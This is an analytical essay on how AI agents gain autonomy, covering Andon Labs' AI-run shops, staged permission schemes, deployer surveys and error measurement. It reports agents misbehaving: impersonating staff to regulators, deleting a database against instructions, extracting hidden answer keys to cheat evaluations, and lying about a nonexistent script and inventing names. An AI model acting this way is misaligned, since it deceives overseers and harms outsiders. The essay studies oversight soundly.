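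Barmann (2026), however, in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon. Education and marketing are compatible aims, but they can favour different evidence. An anecdote about eggs attracts attention, while a count of how often staff intervened would be more useful to a company deciding how much to trust an agent.

Any developer, including one that monitors nothing, can justify going first by saying that agents are coming regardless. The argument is strongest for a deployment that is smaller, more closely monitored and more openly reported than what would otherwise happen. Andon can fairly claim the smaller scale and closer monitoring, and some of the openness.

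Iterative deployment, like the argument about slow failures, supports early release more clearly than early autonomy. OpenAI could give millions of people a new model as an assistant and learn a great deal while those people checked its work. But society can't learn from this how people treat an agent they know nobody is supervising.

### Who pays for the lessons

Early failures often harm people other than those who learn from them. Willison objects that Andon's café wastes the time of people who never agreed to take part. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back. Suppliers had to deal with its emergency emails. PYMNTS reports that Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Willison thinks people should approve any outgoing action that affects others.

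Andon does employ its San Francisco staff directly and guarantee their pay, and it says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, though it adds "for now". The staff also knew, at least by the time they started work, that they would be part of an experiment. None of this helps the suppliers or the police.

The evidence of harm in the OECD's database of AI incidents is weaker than its official source suggests. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists false statements, surveillance of workers and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) says in its summary that no direct harm has occurred, but says in its reasoning that the café directly violated labour rights. The summary is AI-generated, and the database carries a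 warning not to treat its entries as the OECD's official views.

Even so, Willison's proposal seems right for experiments like these. Reading a few outgoing emails a day takes little time, and Andon did so when it stopped the message to MIT. Andon could still let the agent waste company money on gloves and tomatoes. Andon would learn less about how outsiders react to an unsupervised agent, but it could ask some suppliers to take part knowingly.

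### Rare and irreversible failures

Small deployments reveal common failures, but the failures that matter most may be rare. Suppose seven vending machines ran for a year, or 2,555 machine-days, without a serious failure. By the rule of three, that record would still be compatible with a serious failure about once every 850 machine-days. A company that installed 10,000 machines could therefore have nearly 12 serious failures a day.

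Supporters of autonomy-first can reply that a supervised trial of the same size would prove no more. They are right, and running a few agents for a few months can't rule out rare disasters under either order. But if a rare failure does occur during the trial, an attentive reviewer may catch it in a draft, whereas a company without one would learn of it after the damage was done.

Companies also learn from some mistakes too late to repair the damage. A shop that pays the wrong customer can tighten its rules for the next one, but a company whose agent publishes private messages can't make them private again. The usual answer is to keep early deployments small, which limits losses that grow with the number of machines or customers. But a single agent with access to something valuable can still do serious damage in a small trial, because the worst it can do depends on its tools and data. Andon's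 agent could promise a truck for $1 without ruining the company because it had no way to buy one. If the same agent had controlled the company's main bank account, the company could have lost much more money in an equally small trial.

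## Can autonomy be widened step by step, and is that what deployers do?

A company can let an agent do some work alone while keeping it away from the main bank account. Under staged autonomy, the agent gains permissions in steps. At first it only proposes an action, and a person carries it out. Later it prepares the action and waits for approval. Eventually it acts alone within limits, and a person handles exceptions. GitLab, which sells software-development tools, recommends roughly this sequence in its guidance on agents and compares it to learning to crawl, walk and run.

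Each step needs a threshold, a minimum number of cases and a rule for withdrawing the permission if the agent gets worse. GitLab advises companies to set a success rate "over enough instances" before they widen an agent's autonomy, but it gives no numbers and no rule for withdrawal.

When an agent moves from proposing refunds to issuing them with approval, an employee still decides on each refund but can click "approve" without reading the amount. Before, the employee had to read it to type it into the payment system. After the change, the shop should therefore measure again how many of the agent's mistakes the employee catches.

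### One kind of refund at a time

It makes more sense to widen autonomy for one kind of action at a time than for the whole agent at once. If the agent fails only on claims for voucher orders, a single decision for all claims would give it either too much autonomy on those or too little on the rest.

Suppose the shop wants to be 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of a given kind of claim before the agent may pay such claims alone. By the rule of three, that takes about 300 drafts without a mistake. With invented numbers of claims, the plan might look like this:

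| Kind of claim | Number of claims | Time to collect 300 cases | What the shop allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened goods under $30 | 200 a day | 2 days | The agent pays alone after a clean record |
| Other refunds up to $200 | 100 a day | 3 days | The agent pays alone after a clean record, under a daily cap |
| Voucher orders | 80 a day | 4 days | The agent only proposes, because it misreads them |
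| Refunds from $200 to $1,000 | 20 a day | 15 days | An employee approves each one until the record is complete |
| Refunds above $1,000 | 2 a week | about 3 years | An employee approves each one |

Two days is too short to include a sale or a holiday, so the shop might also require a full month. On the other hand, if a review costs $5 and catches 80% of mistakes, checking refunds under $30 saves more than it costs only if the agent gets more than a fifth of them wrong. The 1% threshold makes sense mainly if the shop also cares about customers who receive too little.

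The limits matter as much as the threshold. The shop could let the agent pay up to $30 once per order and make it hand any claim it would refuse to a person, so an unsupervised agent would never refuse a customer.

The withdrawal rule could be that an employee checks 20 of the 200 small refunds each day, or 100 in a five-day week, and suspends the permission after finding three mistakes in a week. If the employee spots every mistake in the sample, an agent with a 0.5% failure rate would lose its permission through bad luck in about one week in 70. If the failure rate jumped to 5%, the employee would catch the change within a week about 88% of the time. The agent would make about 50 wrong payments that week, costing the shop at most $1,500.

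One drawback of splitting up permissions is that individually harmless ones can be dangerous together. An agent allowed to change customers' bank details and pay small refunds could send one customer's money to another. The shop would have to test such combinations as well as each kind of action.

### Certificates, release criteria and profiles

Several groups have proposed formal versions of this procedure. Feng and colleagues suggest autonomy certificates, which an outside body such as a government agency, nonprofit or company would issue. A developer would give this body a working copy of its agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own tests and, if they supported the argument, certify the agent at that level. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's model,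 tools or surroundings changed, though renewal could be faster for minor changes.

This certificate mainly shows how much an agent involves people rather than how well it works. A refund agent that gets half its amounts wrong could earn a level 4 certificate if it always stops for approval when it should. The shop would still need its own error figures before removing the approval step.

The researchers and officials who met in Singapore in 2026 give the deployer a larger role. Under their principle of validated deployment, the tests for release depend on the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its work and the range of things it can do. The deployer decides which level of autonomy to grant and under what conditions to expand or restrict it, and independent evaluators test the agent in realistic settings. One of their examples is an Amazon Web Services scheme in which agents start under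 mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy when the software detects a security event. The scheme does withdraw autonomy, but a refund agent that slowly became less accurate would not trigger it.

The most detailed proposal comes from finance, in a working draft co-written by Mike Hsu, a former head of the US agency that supervises national banks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a signed record, called a Profile, for each agent that a bank deploys. Each Profile contains a claim, which tests can refute, that the agent works reliably at a stated tier of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls.

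The tiers run from T0, where the agent can only read and suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval and software blocks any action outside its limits. The draft also sorts actions into 12 classes, largely by how hard they are to undo. Drafting a refund would fall into the third class, while paying it would fall into the ninth, "move funds", which the draft lists as irreversible.

A bank has to pass certain tests, and a high average cannot make up for failing one. The Profile expires after a set period, or earlier if something important changes. Adding a more consequential type of action normally voids it, so the refund shop would need a new Profile when its agent moved from drafting payments to making them.

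The evidence behind a Profile can come from the bank's own documents, its own tests or tests by an independent assessor. The weakest evidence for any of the four parts sets the overall level, so a bank can't use an outside test of its spending caps to make an untested claim about human approval look stronger.

Hsu and colleagues also judge an agent's tier by what its reviewers do. At T2, a person approves every material action. If the approval logs show that people accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3 under their draft, regardless of its settings.

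This is a good rule, but the logs are ambiguous. Hsu and colleagues look for reviewers who take their time and sometimes edit or reject a proposal. A very accurate agent gives even a careful reviewer little to edit or reject, so a good reviewer and a bored one could leave similar records. The draft's other test, slipping known mistakes into the queue, distinguishes them better.

A Profile shows what an agent may do now, but it doesn't require the agent to have passed through the lower tiers, and some agents couldn't have. The draft's example of T4 is software that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve each decision. A bank could first run such software alongside its existing system without acting on its decisions, but at some point it would have to let the software decide alone.

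### What companies do in practice

The best evidence on what deployers do comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover the 20 teams and the 86 survey responses about agents already in production or pilot use.

Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent runs fewer than 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 20 teams, 16 use workflows that people laid out in advance. In one of these workflows, an agent helps clinicians get insurance approval by checking the patient's coverage, then the medical need, then the risks. It completes each task by itself but cannot change the overall goals.

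Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle for developers. In their survey, 38% ranked "core technical performance" as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. That category also includes robustness and the ability to serve many users, so the figure for reliability alone is probably lower. But the interviews support the conclusion, since teams described a lack of good tests and errors that increased with task complexity.

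According to Pan and colleagues, companies can use so many unreliable agents because they restrict what the agents can affect. One team's agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers, but it cannot change the live system. Other agents work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where automatic checks run before any change goes live. Some have only the access rights of the employee using them. Only one of the 20 teams lets its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox.

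Restrictions like these partly make up for unreliability. The agent is wrong just as often, but its mistakes produce a bad report or a rejected change instead of a broken service. Most of these companies can also wait for a person. Two thirds of respondents accept response times of minutes or longer, and the agent is often still much faster than the employee who did the work before.

This looks like the early stages of staged autonomy, but the study recorded each agent only once, so it doesn't show that companies move on to the later stages. Interviewed teams reported staging releases by audience, starting with their own employees, where mistakes matter less and experts are close by. However, research prototypes run for more steps than deployed agents, and Pan and colleagues think developers reduce autonomy as they prepare for release.

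Many teams also lack the means to apply a numerical threshold. Fifteen of the 20 have no set of test cases with expected answers and rely instead on user feedback, comparisons between versions, and monitoring. Sometimes the right answer becomes known only later. The insurance team, for example, may not learn of a mistake until a patient's approval is delayed or money is lost.

The sample isn't representative. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, an online course and industry events, and companies embarrassed by their agents had little reason to take part. Even if the sample were random, 60 answers would give the 68% figure a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A step count also doesn't show what an agent did before the person intervened. The refund agent needs about five steps per claim, so it could pay a customer well before reaching a 10-step limit.

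The answers also date from 2025, and deployers may have given newer models more freedom since. Hsu and colleagues give a few newer examples, but in these too the agents mostly make proposals. Stripe, a payments company, reports that each week it merges more than 1,300 code changes that agents wrote and people reviewed. At DBS, a Singapore bank, about 1,500 employees use agents to draft credit assessments.

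GitLab describes one company that did widen an agent's role in steps. Its first AI code reviewer was noisy and sometimes wrong, and engineers stopped trusting it. The company then tried commercial tools with a few teams, found that they caught problems people had missed, and expanded their use. Later it let an agent attempt a fix before any person looked at the problem, though a person still does the final check.

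### How users of a coding agent loosen control

Individual users seem to widen autonomy more readily than companies do. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and Claude's next stop.)

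Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users switch from approving each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues against laws that would require people to approve every action, and would rather regulators focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene.

The Decoder is more cautious and points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They interrupt only four more times per 100 turns, and many interruptions are not corrections. Across all users, about a third of interruptions corrected Claude or gave it missing technical information. Others happened because Claude was slow or the user already had enough help. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they correct Claude or give it missing information in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic doesn't report how many mistakes users missed, so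 the low rate could mean that Claude made few mistakes or that users overlooked many.

The users with 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so these users averaged at least about five sessions a day. People who use a tool that heavily probably trusted it more from the beginning. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may only mean that users had found the setting that changes this.

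This is not quite staged autonomy, because users relax control as they gain confidence, without a threshold or a rule for going back, and full auto-approval covers every kind of action at once. This approach may still be sensible in programming, where a user can run the code to see whether it works and often undo a bad change. Anthropic warns that the pattern may not carry over to fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

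In Anthropic's data on other companies' software that uses Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving every step is less practical when there are more steps, so people supervise less closely where an agent has more chances to go wrong. But complex tasks aren't always high-stakes. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of all the actions were irreversible, although that is still about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million.

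### What a supervised record leaves out

An agent's record under review may not reliably predict how it will act alone, partly because each stage depends on a different ability. While an employee approves every refund, the shop learns how accurate the agent's drafts are. Once the agent decides which claims to pass on to an employee, it also needs to recognise when its own decisions are doubtful, which most models in the Princeton tests could not do. When nobody is on call, the outcome depends on whether the limits on the agent work and whether the shop can reverse a mistake.

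Some evidence suggests that agents can tell when to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. But the company concedes that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

The shop could test this during the approval stage, before it stops reviewing. The agent could mark the claims it would have passed on, and the shop could compare those marks with the agent's mistakes. Hsu and colleagues would also measure how long a person takes to respond to a handover and how long they need to regain control, and record what the agent does in the meantime.

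As a further precaution, a deployer could let the agent pay a random 5% of small refunds without approval and check all of those payments afterwards. This would show how the agent handles the consequences of its own mistakes, but not how dishonest customers behave once they know nobody is checking, because at 5% they probably wouldn't notice.

Self-driving cars have the same problem. Tesla sells a system that drives while the customer supervises. Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, but it first tested with safety drivers and made a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Supervised miles measure the car and its driver together, so a crash the driver prevented doesn't count against the car. The driver may also become less attentive as the car improves, as people who review a good agent do.

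Driverless miles are better evidence, but measuring rare events takes a great many of them. US roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 million driverless miles without a death to show that its cars are no deadlier than average.

The comparison can't show which order is better for agents. Tesla and Waymo use different sensors and software and drive in different places, so a difference in their crash rates could have causes other than supervised release. Agents can also take a far wider range of actions than cars, as Hsu and colleagues note.

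### When the model changes

Frequent model updates also complicate staged autonomy, because an update can invalidate the certificate or Profile that a permission is based on. One team told Pan and colleagues that it runs old models alongside new ones because an upgrade can break an agent whose instructions and tests were built around the old model.

After a model change, the refund shop can rebuild its record on small refunds in two days. Rebuilding its record on refunds above $1,000 takes three years, and the shop would almost certainly change the model again before then. Frequent updates therefore keep rare actions under review indefinitely, and these are often the actions with the most at stake.

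The burden also multiplies when many agents share the same software. BNY, a US bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a single platform. Under the Profile system, a material change to such a platform would void the Profiles of the platform and every agent that relies on it. Hsu and colleagues want platforms to track which agents depend on which parts, so that a small update affects only some agents.

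A strict rule that every new model resets the record could lead a company to keep an old model that makes more mistakes, or to install the new one without reporting the change. It would take less work to give both models the same claims and let only the old one pay them. If they agree on 98% of 400 claims a day, an employee has to examine only the other eight. This would quickly reveal new mistakes, but not those that both models make.

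### Pressure on the threshold

The company that sets the threshold usually saves money when its agent passes, and GitLab's guidance seems to add to the pressure to widen autonomy. It says that once a step has met its threshold, regular reviews should examine why autonomy has not widened. That is useful for a company that pays people to approve harmless actions out of habit. But a company that never asks whether an agent should lose a permission will tend only to widen autonomy.

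A company can also weaken a threshold without changing the number. Suppose the refund shop restarts its count after each mistake and promotes the agent as soon as the count reaches 300 correct small refunds. An agent that fails 1% of the time, which the threshold is meant to exclude, would get there after about 1,900 claims on average, or about 10 days at 200 claims a day. To avoid this, the shop has to decide in advance which cases count and include every mistake since the agent last changed.

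Having someone outside the team decide whether to widen an agent's autonomy would help. Feng and colleagues' certificates rely on an outside body, and the highest level of a Profile requires an independent assessor. That may be too expensive for a small company, but it can at least write down its threshold and withdrawal rule before it starts counting.

### Actions that stay under review

Some deployers seem to expect a person to remain involved permanently, although staged autonomy suggests that an agent can eventually earn any permission. Pan and colleagues found that even agents serving outside customers typically assist experts who check the results, and they argue that human review could last as a deliberate design principle, not just a temporary fix. But they are interpreting how companies worked in 2025, and a company that reviews everything because its agent is unreliable may stop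 when the agent improves.

The better argument for permanent review is that some actions are so harmful when they go wrong that no realistic record would be long enough to justify removing it, and others, such as filing a report with a regulator, need a person who can answer for them. Hsu and colleagues' list of actions separates the stakes from the degree of autonomy. Considering only the type of action, they rate an agent that reads data with no supervision as less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval.

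But the value of permanent review depends on the reviewer. Hsu and colleagues think a T4 agent with well-tested limits may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable. Feng and colleagues add that a person can make the result worse if the information is too complex for them to follow. For some dangerous actions, it may be better to deny the agent permission than to rely on someone clicking "approve".

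For rare, serious actions, it hardly matters which view a company takes. The refund shop would keep reviewing refunds above $1,000 either way, because it can't collect enough cases. The views differ on common, serious actions. If a company makes 200 supplier payments a day and a mistake costs $10,000, it could take just 24 days to collect the 4,800 clean cases it needs. Staged autonomy would then let the agent pay suppliers alone, while a permanent rule would still require a person to approve every payment. The permanent rule is worth keeping if one wrong payment could be far larger than any in the record, and if the person approving the payments still reads them.

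## What does an unwanted outcome show about an agent?

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer $90 for a cracked kettle that cost $60. Someone who wants reliability first might say that the agent wasn't ready to work alone, or even that it isn't really autonomous. Someone who wants autonomy first might say that the agent made its own decision and that the shop has now found something to fix. They can disagree even if they agree on every fact, because who made this decision is a separate question from how well the agent decides in general.

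### Evidence about autonomy and evidence about reliability

The record of who approved what is the evidence of an agent's autonomy. If the agent chose the amount and sent the $90 without asking anyone, the payment is evidence of autonomy, just as a correct payment made the same way would be. If an employee clicked "approve", the agent had less autonomy, though the shop lost the same $30.

Some failures show that an agent is less autonomous. If the agent stalls on a claim until an employee tells it what to do, it has depended on a person, as Andon's shop manager Luna did when staff had to remind it to act. An agent that needs the same prompting and then pays the right amount is no more autonomous, because it has depended on a person just as much.

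The $90 payment also counts against the agent's reliability, though how much depends on the cause. Suppose the shop thinks it equally likely that its agent gets 1% or 10% of claims wrong. A wrong payment is ten times as likely from the worse agent, so the shop should raise its estimate of the chance that it has the worse agent from 50% to about 91%. A correct payment would only have lowered that estimate to about 48%, and it takes about 24 correct payments to cancel out one mistake.

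This calculation assumes that the agent caused the mistake. If errors in the shop's records make another 5% of payments wrong whichever agent it has, a wrong payment is only two and a half times as likely with the worse agent. The chance that the shop has the worse agent then rises to about 71% instead.

The calculation also leaves out severity. The shop might accept small overpayments on 1% of claims, but it could not accept an emptied account at that rate.

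A single good result is weak evidence that an agent is either reliable or independent. An agent that refuses every claim makes no mistakes on a day when all the claims are invalid. Hidden help can also make an agent look better than it is. Andon Labs found that its vending agents stayed on track more often when staff or well-meaning customers reminded them to make a profit. Someone who saw only the resulting prices might have credited the agents with both good judgement and independence.

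### Does autonomy include competence?

People often use "autonomous" in a more demanding sense. A manager who says a new employee can work autonomously usually means the employee does the job well without help. In Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation, an agent likewise reaches the highest level only if it succeeds often enough alone. In this sense the wrong refund does count against the agent's autonomy, because the agent needed help to get it right.

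That is useful to measure, but it is a poor definition of autonomy. Under this definition, an agent with unsupervised access to the shop's account would become less autonomous if customers started sending harder claims, even though its permissions had not changed. "Autonomous but unreliable" would also be a contradiction, although it describes the agent that worries people who want reliability first. And nobody could put autonomy first, because no agent could be autonomous before it was reliable.

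On another version of the view, an agent acts autonomously only while it pursues the aims of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The argument is that a deployer delegates authority for a purpose, so anything the agent does outside that purpose is a malfunction. Replit's assistant would therefore not have been acting autonomously when it deleted a live database against instructions. Rabanser and colleagues cite this incident as a failure of reliability.

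This is right about authority, since the shop never authorised a $30 gift. But an agent can take actions without approval that it has no authority to take, and those are often the actions a deployer most needs to know about. An agent that gets round an approval step has more autonomy in practice than its deployer granted.

The disagreement is partly about what "autonomy" means. Anyone who prefers the demanding sense can keep it, as long as they have another term for acting without approval and don't treat a failure as a sign that a person was in control.

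### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told participants about other people's medical decisions and gambles and how they turned out. Participants had all the information the decision-makers had, yet they rated the thinking as better when the result was good.

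The refund shop could make the same mistake. Suppose two customers send equally convincing photos of a cracked kettle and the agent pays both, but one photo turns out to be fake. The two decisions were equally good if the agent had no way to detect the fake. But if the shop's policy required an image check and the agent skipped it both times, they were equally bad, including the decision to pay the customer whose photo was real.

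Results are still useful when there are many of them. One payment to a fraudster shows little about the agent's judgement. But if 8% of the agent's payments go to fraudsters, compared with 2% when employees handled similar claims, bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

### Five causes of one wrong refund

The $90 payment could have at least five causes.

The shop's instructions may be unclear. Suppose the policy promised a refund for "the order", and the customer's order also included a $30 toaster that arrived intact. The agent took the policy literally and refunded the whole order.

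The agent may have excessive permissions. The shop might have connected it to a goodwill-credit tool meant for managers, with no limit and no rule about its use. The agent then added $30 for the customer's trouble.

A tool or record may be faulty. The agent refunded the price in the order database, but someone had entered the kettle at $90.

The error may be erratic. In that case, the policy, permissions and records were all fine, and the agent usually pays $60 on claims like this, but this time it copied a figure from the wrong line.

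The agent may instead be consistently pursuing the wrong aim. If its training rewarded it for satisfying customers, it might pay extra whenever a customer sounds annoyed. Andon Labs describes something like this in the agent that sold store credit at a huge loss. A customer had asked it to include scores for "trust" and "business" in every message, and it seemed far more focused on those scores than on profit.

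Unclear instructions, excessive permissions and faulty records are largely the shop's responsibility, so they count less against the agent's reliability. They still count somewhat, because a careful employee might have asked what "the order" meant or wondered why a cheap kettle cost $90. A loss can also have more than one cause. A payment tool that capped refunds at the item's price would have stopped the erratic payment, so excessive permissions contributed to that loss too.

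### Four checks

The shop can first rerun the task in a copy of its system that cannot send money, with the same model, instructions and records. If the agent pays $60 in nine reruns out of ten, the error is probably erratic, although an ambiguous policy can also produce mixed results if the agent reads it differently each time. If the agent pays $90 every time, the cause is systematic. The shop can then change one thing at a time. For example, it can rewrite the complaint in a cheerful tone and check whether the agent still pays the extra $30.

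An agent that makes a mistake once in ten attempts will get five reruns in a row right 59% of the time, so the shop might wrongly conclude from a few reruns that the problem has gone away.

The next check is to read the full record of actions, including what each tool returned and whether anyone stepped in. *SABER* (Cuadron et al., 2025) found that agents' failures cluster in the few steps that change data, although some of its results are not statistically significant. Payments and account changes are therefore a sensible place to start. It also found that errors become more frequent as an agent has more text to track, and that a run can begin correctly and drift later, so the cause may lie well before the payment.

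The shop should also check whether the agent was authorised to make the payment. If the agent was allowed to grant goodwill credit, the shop needs to change the permission. If the shop had forbidden such credit and the agent found another way to pay it, the failure counts heavily against the agent, however small the sum.

Finally, the shop can ask what a competent person would have done with the same information. To guard against outcome bias, it could show several employees the record up to the payment without telling them how the case turned out. If most of them would also have refunded the toaster, the policy needs rewriting.

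| Cause | Rerunning the task | Record of actions | Authorised scope | A competent person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Same mistake, or a mixture of readings | The agent follows one reading of the policy | Within it | Might do the same, or ask |
| Excessive permissions | Often the same mistake | The agent uses a tool it did not need | Within it, but the scope is too wide | Would probably ask first |
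| Faulty tool or record | Same mistake until someone repairs the fault | The wrong figure comes from the tool | Within it | Would do the same unless the figure looked odd |
| Erratic error | Mostly correct | A slip at one step | Within or outside it | Would get it right |
| Wrong aim | Same mistake in similar cases | Repeated choices that favour the same aim | Within or outside it | Would choose differently |

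### Systematic and erratic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the rerun into a measurement. They run a model on the same task many times and split its average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance, called error-incoherence, runs from 0 when errors are entirely systematic to 1 when they are entirely erratic.

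If the right refund is $60, an agent that always pays $70 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so it scores 0. An agent that pays $50 half the time and $70 the other half also has an error of 100, but all of it is variance, so it scores 1. An agent that alternates between $60 and $80 has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 100, and scores 0.5.

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, which come in several sizes. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, questions about AI safety, and 500 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Models attempted each task at least 30 times, so each model did at least 15,000 runs on the programming tasks alone.

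In every setting, errors were more erratic when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so the team also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Both were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer attempts were substantially more erratic. The effect of model size was mixed. Errors from larger Qwen3 models were more systematic on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest.

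Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, one failure in a long job would be little help to a deployer in predicting the next, so a developer who fixes failures one by one might make slow progress.

Combining several answers to the same question can reduce erratic errors. When the team averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. The refund shop could ask for five drafts and pay the most common amount. This would not correct a systematic error, and it would only work before the shop sends a payment.

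RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects mainly to the definition of error-incoherence. The measure is a proportion, so a nearly perfect model scores close to 1 if its rare errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0.

This objection is fair, and it is clearest for pass-or-fail results. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. An agent that passes nine times in ten therefore scores higher (0.9) than one that passes once in ten (0.1). But this arithmetic doesn't easily explain the main finding. On the longer programming runs, the score rose even though models failed more of the tests, which by itself should have lowered the score.

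RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as systematic as smaller models' errors, and that the results don't justify predictions about far more capable AI. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it. But in his reply to RobertM's post he defended the paper. He said that the link between task length and how systematic errors are is extremely robust, while the link with model size is complex. He expects measured trends in errors to predict the behaviour of advanced systems better than thought experiments do.

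Another of RobertM's points matters more for the refund shop. A model can fail consistently because it can't do better, without being inclined towards any other goal. An unclear policy or a wrong price in the database could also make the agent's errors perfectly systematic. A low score therefore can't show that an agent has the wrong goal.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the main finding. A short chain of reasoning may support only one plausible answer, while a long one can support several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. This seems plausible for multiple-choice questions but is harder to apply to programming, where the same pattern appeared. However, more actions also give a program more ways to turn out differently.

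A third post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, divides the erratic errors into three kinds. An agent may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or take everything into account and still choose badly. To tell these apart, the shop could repeat the refund policy just before the payment step. If the agent then pays correctly, it had probably lost track of the policy. If not, the shop could give the agent an explicit way to ask an employee. Mistakes that continue after both changes would suggest that the agent has the wrong aim. The post predicts that lost information explains most erratic errors in long runs, but reports no tests of this.

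### When the answer key is wrong

Sometimes the agent acted correctly but was misjudged. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer service test that the Princeton group used. According to Princeton University, some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel flights in violation of the airline's policy, so an agent that followed the policy failed and one that broke it could pass. Some requests were ambiguous, and others were impossible because they involved dates in the past.

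If the right action counted as wrong in all 24 tasks, a perfect agent would score only 52%. If it also reported full confidence every time, its Brier score would be 0.52 instead of 1, and it would look badly overconfident.

Rabanser and colleagues saw an effect of this kind when they compared the full test with the 26 sound tasks. Accuracy was significantly higher on the sound tasks, and predictability improved more noticeably than any other part of reliability. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent marked wrong on every run due to a faulty answer key is already perfectly consistent.

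Such an agent would also have an error-incoherence of 0, the value Hägele and colleagues associate with systematic misalignment. Their calculation assumes the answer key contains no mistakes. If it does contain mistakes, a well-behaved agent and one with a wrong aim can get the same score, and someone has to compare their actions with the policy to tell them apart.

### Whether cheating counts as success

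An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it was not supposed to see.

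METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although they come from the same runs. METR considers none of them robust. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

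When measuring reliability, it seems right to count cheating as failure, because a user who asked for a working program doesn't have one if the agent only fooled the tests. When measuring capability, that may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting the attempt as a success is too generous because the model never showed that it could. If the model chose the forbidden route without asking anyone, the attempt is evidence of autonomy however METR scores it.

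The cause of the cheating is less clear. METR believes the exact wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, so unclear instructions might explain some of the cheating. Rerunning the same tasks with an explicit list of forbidden methods would help show how much.

METR found the model's overt misbehaviour partly reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents in which the model concealed what it had done, and METR takes this as a sign that the company would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record is indeed ambiguous, but METR's reassurance seems a little optimistic, since monitoring that catches obvious misbehaviour could still miss subtle misbehaviour.

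### Deception, invention and forgetting

False statements are especially hard to trace to a cause. Andon Labs reports that deception by its agents can be hard to distinguish from hallucination (a model's invention of false information) and forgetfulness. The agents sometimes gave customers wrong information about special orders, usually because the correct information no longer fitted into the text the model could take in or because the agent had not used a tool to check. When someone pointed out the mistake, the agent apologised and corrected it.

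Other cases looked more deliberate. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a script that filled an Amazon shopping cart and left the final click to a person. When Andon's staff doubted this, the agent named the script and listed its inputs. When they warned that they might shut the agent down, it offered to stop using the script but never admitted that the script did not exist.

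Another agent, running on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, told Andon co-founder Lukas Petersson that a pricing team set its prices. When he asked for names, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had none and should not fabricate real names. It then gave him four invented names and job titles.

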